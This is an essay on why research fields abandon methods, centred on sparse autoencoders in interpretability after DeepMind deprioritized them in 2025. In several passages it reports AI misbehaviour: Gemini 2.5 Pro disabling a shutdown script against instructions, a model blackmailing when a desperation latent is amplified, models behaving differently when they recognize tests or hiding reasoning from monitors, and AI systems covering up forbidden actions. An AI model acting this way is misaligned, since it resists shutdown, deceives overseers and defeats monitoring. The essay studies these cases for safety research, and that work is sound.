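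Nobody knows the values of *p* and *k* for SAEs, so the model can't be used to calculate how many people should keep working on them. But it does explain why it can be reasonable to work on a method one thinks is inferior. Kitcher argued that a researcher who cared only about reaching the truth personally should pursue the best-supported theory, and that working on the other one makes sense mainly because colleagues are covering the favourite. His example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off than if they had given up too.

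### How early bad luck can spread

The researchers in Kitcher's model know how promising each method is. In a model the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, researchers have to learn this from experience, and they can all end up with the worse method. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's model and tests how far its results extend.

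In each round, every simulated researcher picks whichever of two methods seems better, tries it 1,000 times, and sees how often it worked. Researchers also see the results of their neighbours in a network. Each researcher's opinion of a method works like a record of α successes and β failures, with an expected success rate of α/(α + β). The records start small and random, and new results are added to them. For example, someone who starts with 3 successes and 3 failures expects a rate of 50%. If the next ten tries produce two successes, the record becomes 5 successes and 11 failures, and the expected rate falls to 31%.

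Everyone in the model uses whichever method seems better, so once they all prefer the worse one, nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. This can easily happen because the two success rates differ by only 0.001, while chance typically moves the observed rate over 1,000 tries by about 0.016. In nearly half of all batches of that size, the better method's observed rate falls below the worse method's true rate.

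Zollman compared several networks, including a cycle, where everyone has two neighbours, and a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. The cycle settled on the better method more often, though it took longer. In a complete network, an unlucky batch of results reaches everyone at once and can turn them all away from the better method. In a cycle, it reaches only three people, and the others may go on producing results that persuade those three to return to it. A wheel, which is a cycle with one person in the middle connected to everybody, came out between the two. DeepMind's team is a little like the person in the middle, since many people in the field read its work and Nanda mentors many young researchers.

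Stubbornness can also protect a field. Someone who starts with a record of 300 successes and 300 failures lowers their expected success rate only to 49.5% after two successes in ten tries. When Zollman allowed starting records in the thousands, the complete network became the most reliable, because its members took longer to give up on a method and still shared everything they learned. In a cycle, stubborn researchers often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. A field therefore does best when its members disagree for a while and then agree, which Zollman called transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024) argues that many factors that help human teams solve problems, including individual inertia and noisy communication, work by maintaining this diversity.

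Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. In 1954, the prominent gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was the main cause of ulcers. Palmer's study was large and careful, but a flaw in its method affected every biopsy, much as a flaw in Gemma Scope could have affected both the DeepMind team's negative study and the three others it cited.

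Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse networks help only under narrow conditions. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting, varying the gap between the methods, the number of tries per round, and the network size. With ten researchers and 1,000 tries, raising the gap from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the cycle's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 0.025 the advantage was gone. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original gap, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The cycle always found it but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

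Limiting communication helps only when a small group has little data and the methods are hard to tell apart. Interpretability researchers may be in that position, since the few negative studies of SAEs overlapped. But in Zollman's model, when two methods differ by one success in a thousand, choosing the worse one hardly matters. The mistake would matter much only if the methods look similar now and one of them could become much better, and methods in the model never improve.

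Even where the effect exists, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Some researchers can keep testing the method that seems worse, or the field can require a certain amount of data before rejecting anything. Rosenstock and colleagues also found that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed. On this view, DeepMind's team was right to publish its negative results, and a few other groups should keep testing SAEs to protect the field from bad luck.

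### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

People who warn against abandoning a method too early usually cite neural networks. In the late 1950s, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. Rival researchers worked on symbolic AI, programming computers with explicit symbols and rules. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured the symbolic approach, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study. In the familiar story, the book halted neural network research until the 1980s.

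The book's proofs were about perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. The output unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum is above a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and should fire when exactly one of them is on. Each weight must then be greater than θ. The unit must stay off when neither input is on, so θ cannot be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and cancels their effect on the output.

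Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had a fixed layer of detectors in front of the adjustable weights, and each detector looked at a limited part of the image. A perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at the whole image. It can tell whether a figure is in one piece only if some detector looks at more and more points as the image gets larger.

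None of this showed that networks with several adjustable layers would fail. Minsky and Papert offered only their intuitive judgement that extending the approach to such networks would be sterile. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that people nevertheless took their book as showing that the whole approach was not worth pursuing. Papert later complained that AI researchers had "appropriated" the work as proof that neural networks were universally bad, but by then interest in the networks had revived, and he had a reason to distance himself from that reading.

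Rosenblatt's colleague, the mathematician David Block, objected in 1970 that no perceptron enthusiast thought of the single-layer machine as typical, and that the potential of more complex ones was mostly unexplored. He also questioned the tests. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, and people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a perceptron's failure at this task did not count for much against him.

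Olazaran's interviews show that, contrary to the familiar story, two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly tried to train networks with several adjustable layers but never found a general rule for doing it. By the mid-1960s the group was having more success with adaptive antennas and filters, using a learning rule it had invented for neural networks. Widrow told Olazaran that if anything made him switch, it was the lack of success with multilayer networks.

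The group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same problem and was running out of money. Around 1965 or 1966 it turned to symbolic AI, hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language LISP, and later won military funding for a mobile robot. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in 1971. But Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. The office made grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, according to Denicoff, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had backed symbolic AI and could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions.

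Money was also getting tighter for reasons unrelated to perceptrons. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required the research it funded to have direct military relevance. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell blamed the amendment for the loss of his grants. Digital computers were also improving quickly, which helped symbolic AI more than it helped the partly analogue machines that neural network researchers had built.

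The early departures came before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, so the book can't have caused them, but Minsky's earlier criticism may have contributed. He had criticized perceptrons in print in 1961, argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, and advised the Stanford Research Institute a couple of times. The book probably served mainly to discourage people from returning to neural networks or starting work on them. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout this period, later described its effect as dampening.

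Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the rise of symbolic AI, including its authority and its system for allocating resources, led to the belief that neural networks had to be abandoned. He argues persuasively that the perceptron theorems did not justify this belief. But his interviews show a real technical obstacle, and Widrow's decision to leave neural network research looks reasonable for his group.

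In the 1970s only a few researchers continued working on neural networks, more of them in Europe than before, and mostly outside the main centres of AI. In the 1980s researchers began to train networks with several layers successfully, using back-propagation. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers. The minority that stayed was therefore very valuable, as we would expect from Kitcher's model.

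It is less clear that a larger minority would have brought success much sooner. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped, because the necessary hardware did not exist. Neural networks are also famous because they came back, which most abandoned methods don't, so we can't use this case to estimate how often abandoning a method is a mistake.

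### What would show herding now

Researchers herd when they leave a method because others have left, without evidence or reasons of their own. In the earlier example, a method is equally likely to be a major advance or a modest tool, and one failed test lowers the chance of a major advance from 50% to 36%. Suppose five researchers read about the failure and leave. A sixth who counts each departure as another independent failure will put the chance at about 3%, although there has been only one test.

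Comparing the number of SAE papers before and after DeepMind's March 2025 announcement would be a first step in measuring its effect on the field. The count should separate papers that try to improve SAEs from papers that use them, because DeepMind's team deprioritized only the former. Papers appear months after researchers choose a project, so a fall in April 2025 would be weak evidence of the announcement's effect. The comparison should include other interpretability methods too, in case the whole field was growing or shrinking.

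Staff numbers would reflect a change sooner than papers would, but they are harder to get. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of the field, includes two rough estimates. Its *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are trying to break models down into their working parts. Its *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for work that applies simpler tools, such as probes and steering, directly to safety problems.

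These figures are weak evidence about SAEs. The survey gives no method for either estimate. Lee Sharkey appears on both lists of researchers, so the groups may overlap. Hardly any of the papers listed under reverse engineering are about SAEs, so the 100 to 200 people are not a count of SAE researchers. The estimates also cover a single year, so they cannot show whether anyone moved between the groups. If they are roughly right, the field had not abandoned ambitious interpretability for the more practical kind in 2025. But SAE research could have collapsed or grown without changing either figure much.

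Even a sharp fall in SAE research after March 2025 would not prove herding. People who read the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, which also came out in early 2025, could have independently reached the same conclusion as DeepMind's team. Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute similarly left neural networks at about the same time after running into the same training problem.

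Knowing why researchers left would help separate the two explanations. Garriga-Alonso reports that people kept telling him SAEs don't work, which suggests that some were repeating a simplified conclusion, but this is one person's account and doesn't show that anyone left for that reason. One could ask former SAE researchers in a survey when they decided to leave, which negative results they had read by then, whether they had read the papers or only summaries, and what SAEs had failed to do in those studies. Someone who remembers that sparse probes did worse on new jailbreaks, and who left for a project with better prospects, probably decided independently, while someone who remembers only that DeepMind stopped working on SAEs probably did not.

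## What sparse autoencoders were used for after March 2025

When Smith and colleagues at DeepMind deprioritized SAE research in March 2025, they said they could imagine returning to it if they found "a particularly important and tractable research direction" or if someone made significant progress on the method's core faults. These are reopening conditions, meaning results stated in advance that would justify returning to a deprioritized method.

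Smith and colleagues gave loose conditions for returning to sparse autoencoders. They did not say how much progress would be significant, what test would show it, or when they would look again. They could have promised, for instance, to return once a sparse probe came within 0.01 AUROC of the dense probe on new jailbreaks. Without a test like that, people can agree about every later result and still disagree about whether the team should return.

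### The evidence in March 2025

The outcome of a decision doesn't reliably show whether it was reasonable, so it helps to start with what the team knew at the time. Sparse autoencoders had failed in the team's own work on harmful requests, and three other studies, which partly overlapped with that work, had also reported negative results. The method had many known faults and had rarely beaten good baselines, and the team had other projects to move to.

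SAEs succeeded in the auditing game, where they helped players find a model's hidden objective, although Marks considered searching text by meaning a good baseline there. The game came out in the same month as DeepMind's announcement, and Smith and colleagues already listed auditing among the "signs of life" for SAEs. The result counts in favour of SAEs, but it was not a later development that the team had failed to foresee.

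The four negative studies had covered only known concepts, and Smith and colleagues still hoped SAEs would help debug mysterious failures. Given that evidence, it was reasonable to move most of the team's effort elsewhere but not to drop SAEs, because nobody had yet tested them much on the tasks where they looked most promising.

### Tracing misbehaviour to latents

OpenAI's interpretability team kept using SAEs for this kind of debugging. The team studied emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In its first study, the team compared a model before and after the bad finetuning and picked out the latents whose activity had changed most. It then steered with each latent and had a language model grade the responses. This method requires two closely related models, and the latents that change most do not necessarily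 cause the misbehaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the first step with one that needs only the misbehaving model. They collected prompts that sometimes led to a good response and sometimes to a bad one. For each latent, they then estimated how much less likely a response would become if the activations returned to their average value in that latent's direction. Doing this exactly would mean running the model once per latent, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have two million of them. The researchers used an approximation that is much cheaper:

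attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the vector of activations at one token of the prompt, *ā* is the average of these vectors over many prompts, and *d* is the latent's direction. The gradient *g* describes how a small change in each activation would change the loss. The loss is low when the model assigns the response a high probability.

For example, the activations might reach 3 in a latent's direction, compared with an average of 1, and each extra unit might lower the loss by 0.2. The attribution is then 0.2 × (3 − 1), or 0.4, so the latent helped to produce the response. A latent at its average value gets an attribution of 0, even if increasing it would strongly affect the response. The researchers averaged the attribution over the prompt and subtracted the attribution for the good response, which removes most of what the two responses share.

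The researchers tested latent attribution on a model finetuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of responses, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the 100 latents with the highest attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour than of the 100 latents whose activity differed most between two models. The same latent ranked first in both cases. Turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because it activates on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable".

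Nobody had predicted that one latent would drive two such different faults, so this is a discovery. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their method only with another way of choosing latents. They could also have used their labelled pairs of good and bad responses to compute a difference in means, a method that steered better than SAEs in AxBench. The directions for the two faults might have been similar, which would have pointed to a common cause without an SAE. The researchers checked that their best latents had larger effects than random ones, but the random ones came from the same trained SAE, and a comparison with a partly random SAE would be a harder test.

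### Two preliminary results from Anthropic

Anthropic researchers also kept using SAEs to examine transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly. An ordinary SAE makes this laborious because it gives separate results for every token. If 50 latents are active at each token, a 1,000-token response produces 50,000 activations to look through, and many concern grammar or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole conversational turn. A whole response then produces about 50 activations. In one example, a model says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

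Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two kinds of SAE on a set of turns. Using only the turn-averaged latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary latents, which often contain phrases from the text. But it preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Der and colleagues did not report a comparison with the obvious alternative, which is to have a language model read the transcript and describe it. Someone reading the transcript would immediately spot the wrong answer about 95. The SAE would be more valuable where the activations contain something the text does not reveal.

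Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, looked at which latents are worth steering with. They used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that cover several layers of a model. Two latents both responded to the word "green" and promoted it, but only one of them, when turned down, changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. The other concerned the numerical codes programmers use for colours, and turning it down changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

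The researchers could tell the two latents apart by looking at which later latents each one influenced. They then tested this more widely on ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with only one latent in each group having a steering effect, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and guessing would average 0.5. With only the passages that activated each latent, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each latent promotes lowered the score to 0.446, and adding the later latents as well lowered it to 0.355. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right latent ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing.

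This result agrees with the earlier finding that the text a latent responds to is a poor guide to its effect on the output. The technique also helped in a safety test in which a model learns that it faces shutdown and has material for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Of several latents related to desperation, only one influenced later latents about acting on desperation, and it was also the only one that made the model blackmail when amplified. Goel and colleagues tested only directions from the dictionary, although they expect their technique to work for any direction.

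### Competition from other methods

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared SAEs with another method on an important task. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing "being in a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by DeepMind's team, reports that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse, so the measured rate may depend on which direction is used.

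The concept of being in a test was known in advance, so this result fits the view that SAEs are mainly useful when nobody has labels. A case from DeepMind is more of a problem for SAEs because it called for a new hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They found and tested this explanation without looking at the model's activations.

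Researchers now have other ways to look for thoughts that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. In an automated version of the auditing game, AI agents with these tools outperformed the baselines. The agents could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data, unlike auditors who rely on semantic search of that data.

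Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers using one matrix per layer. Each matrix measures how small changes in activations affect what comes later, averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. They compared the new version only with other lenses, so their results do not show whether it finds more than an SAE would. But SAEs now have several competitors even at discovery, which Peng and colleagues consider SAEs' strength.

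### Whether the team had reason to return

There is a good case that the first condition, an important and tractable direction, was met for the field. Investigating misaligned models is clearly important, and the OpenAI work suggests that SAEs can contribute. In December 2025, DeepMind's team was still excited about using SAE research to reveal whether a model was scheming, but said that this area was not very neglected and that researchers could much more easily have a large impact by studying models that reason at length. A direction can therefore be worth pursuing without giving this team a reason to return, because others are already pursuing it.

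The second condition, significant progress on core faults, has probably not been met. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but Smith and colleagues already knew about them in March 2025. Later work suggested that many SAEs mix concepts because they have too few active latents, which people can correct. The evidence for these repairs comes mostly from comparisons with other SAEs. Other faults remain. SAEs trained with different seeds still learn partly different latents, and none of the designs tested on Llama represented curved concepts compactly. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four designs recovered less than a tenth of the true features. DeepMind's team also saw no sign that SAEs' reconstruction error would go away.

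### DeepMind's wider change of direction

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had extended its conclusions well beyond SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to explain a neural network almost completely, to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It recommended that researchers choose a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

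The team acted partly out of disappointment, because it thought that ambitious work, including its own, had made too little progress and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length. It was also responding to new opportunities, since models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognizing when they were being tested, and researchers had become better at training models with known faults to practise on.

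Extending a conclusion from one method to a whole approach can easily be an overcorrection, but the team gave reasons beyond SAEs. One is self-repair. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment understates what that part was doing. Another is that models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary models. The team also kept its conclusion narrow, calling ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and arguing only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach.

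### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling SAEs, replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not his team. One of his two reasons for trying to understand neural networks fully is that two explanations of a model's behaviour can be hard to tell apart from outside, for example when the model may be scheming. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

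The second reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models. People who know why a safety technique works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working. Gao thinks many pragmatic techniques will definitely break at some point.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or remove everything outside the circuit they claim to have found, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures, which Gao takes as a reason to work through increasingly strict ones. DeepMind's team would prefer to judge ambitious research by what it achieves on practical tasks, as it would any other research.

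Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, his team trained new models to have few connections, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that his team can extend the technique to existing models.

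One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The commenter still wanted the field to do some ambitious work, because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter argued that using pragmatic tools to correct a model also gives it an incentive to hide its thoughts from those tools, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

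These are good reasons for some people to continue, and they resemble Kitcher's argument for dividing a field between methods. They are weaker reasons for returning to SAEs, because Gao's best example does not use SAEs. They also don't account for what the researchers could have done instead. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because of the other work its researchers gave up. He also wished that they had adopted the pragmatic attitude earlier. Neither Braun nor Shlegeris estimated the gains or the losses.

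### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year after DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models think.

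Much of the explanation is that needs changed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The technique that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may therefore work less often. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

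Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Changed needs cannot fully explain the move, because a complete decomposition of a model's thinking would meet these needs. If the team had been close to achieving one, the same incidents would have been a reason to put more people on it. The move suggests that the team did not expect full decomposition to pay off soon enough. It is much weaker evidence about what the approach could achieve in ten years, because a team with urgent problems might set aside even a promising long-term project.

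The changes at DeepMind and Anthropic are also not independent judgements. DeepMind's team used the steering work by Lindsey's team as its leading example of pragmatic interpretability, so each group had reason to learn from the other.

### How the decision turned out

So far, the March 2025 decision looks right for the team that made it. Its forecast has held up fairly well, since SAEs have not transformed interpretability and their best new uses are in the debugging that Smith and colleagues singled out. But slow progress since 2025 may partly result from this decision and others like it, because a method's faults last longer when people stop trying to fix them. No one can observe what DeepMind's researchers would have found if they had kept working on SAEs.

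The team also protected itself against being wrong by releasing Gemma Scope 2 in the same month it announced its wider change of direction. DeepMind had deprioritized SAEs but not dropped them, so it still spent the considerable resources needed to produce new ones. Researchers elsewhere can now study Gemma 3 models with SAEs without first training their own, and anyone who thinks they have fixed one of the core faults has an up-to-date set to compare with.

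## Two methods taken up again: single neurons and debate

SAEs became popular largely because researchers could not make sense of single neurons. In October and November 2026, several groups argued that most neurons make sense after all, which would remove one of the original reasons for SAEs. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, also had disappointing early results and has done better since. Whether researchers were wrong to lose confidence in either method depends on what they knew at the time.

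### Why researchers left neurons

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has an MLP, which processes each token separately. The neurons in this dispute are the units inside the MLP. They read from the residual stream, a running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. In most recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of that list, *g* and *u*, and combines them:

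activation = σ(*g*) × *u*

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so *g* works as a gate. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed direction and adds the result to the residual stream. Because *u* can be positive or negative, the neuron can either add or subtract that direction. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and each can have a different effect.

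People usually tried to find out what a neuron does by looking at the inputs that activated it most, but those inputs often seemed unrelated. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts outnumber neurons and their directions overlap. For example, two neurons can store three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later part of the network can measure how far the activations reach in each direction and ignore negative results. If only the first concept is active, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first concept registers. If the first two are active together, the activations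 are (0.5, 0.87) and both concepts register at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of topics. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap.

The first neuron in this example responds to all three concepts, which are otherwise unrelated. If real networks work this way, interpreting neurons one by one is hopeless, which is why researchers turned to SAEs.

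Figures from 2023 seemed to confirm that interpreting single neurons was a dead end. Nick Cammarata, who started a project at OpenAI to interpret neurons automatically, reports that it found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

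But a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two concepts have, for example, the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) across two neurons. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so they don't overlap. The 2023 figures showed that people could not read neurons with the tools they had, but did not establish why.

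### A misread circuit and a retrained model

In an informal essay in October 2026, Cammarata took back some of the best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had traced a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of these neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah showed, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

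He also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He kept the size and training data the same but added design improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack unrelated concepts together, but his had broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

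Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemantic neurons developed by branching from one feature to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

His main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one calls a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated in fact predicted that the next word was "boat". Cammarata's tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier text.

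Cammarata may well be right about the *Titanic* neuron, but a person who looks hard enough can find a connection between almost any set of passages. The natural control for the 90% figure is to mix the top passages of two unrelated neurons and count how often the same procedure finds a single job for the mixture. The 90% figure also isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products and services, so it benefits if people believe neural networks are easy to understand.

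### How many neurons a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote, tested the idea more systematically. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the others.

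AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, and the latent for the word "tasks" that Heap and colleagues found in a random network would probably pass it. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

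Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they base their case on strong activations, which have most of the effect on the model and are the easiest to describe.

The sparsity figure comes from one model. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep at each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose:

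| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Goodfire model is also less sparse than it appears. It has one expert that is always on, in addition to those the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, they found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering technique made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did, so much of the apparent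 selectivity in those models may come from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

These results matter more for some purposes than others. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a neuron for deception can look at one neuron at a time, so the total number doesn't matter much. But a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would have to cover 286,000 neurons, even if each one is easy to understand.

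The text used to study a neuron matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people took up this research partly to explain and predict harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web text may do something else on the rare prompt that makes a model misbehave, and its average behaviour would not reveal this.

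### Neurons hidden in sparse dictionaries

If neurons are already interpretable, a sparse dictionary may partly duplicate them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers use transcoders as readable substitutes for MLPs when tracing circuits.

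A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up roughly half of all active latents in late layers. In the Gemma models, the share rose with model size, from 58% to 83%. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

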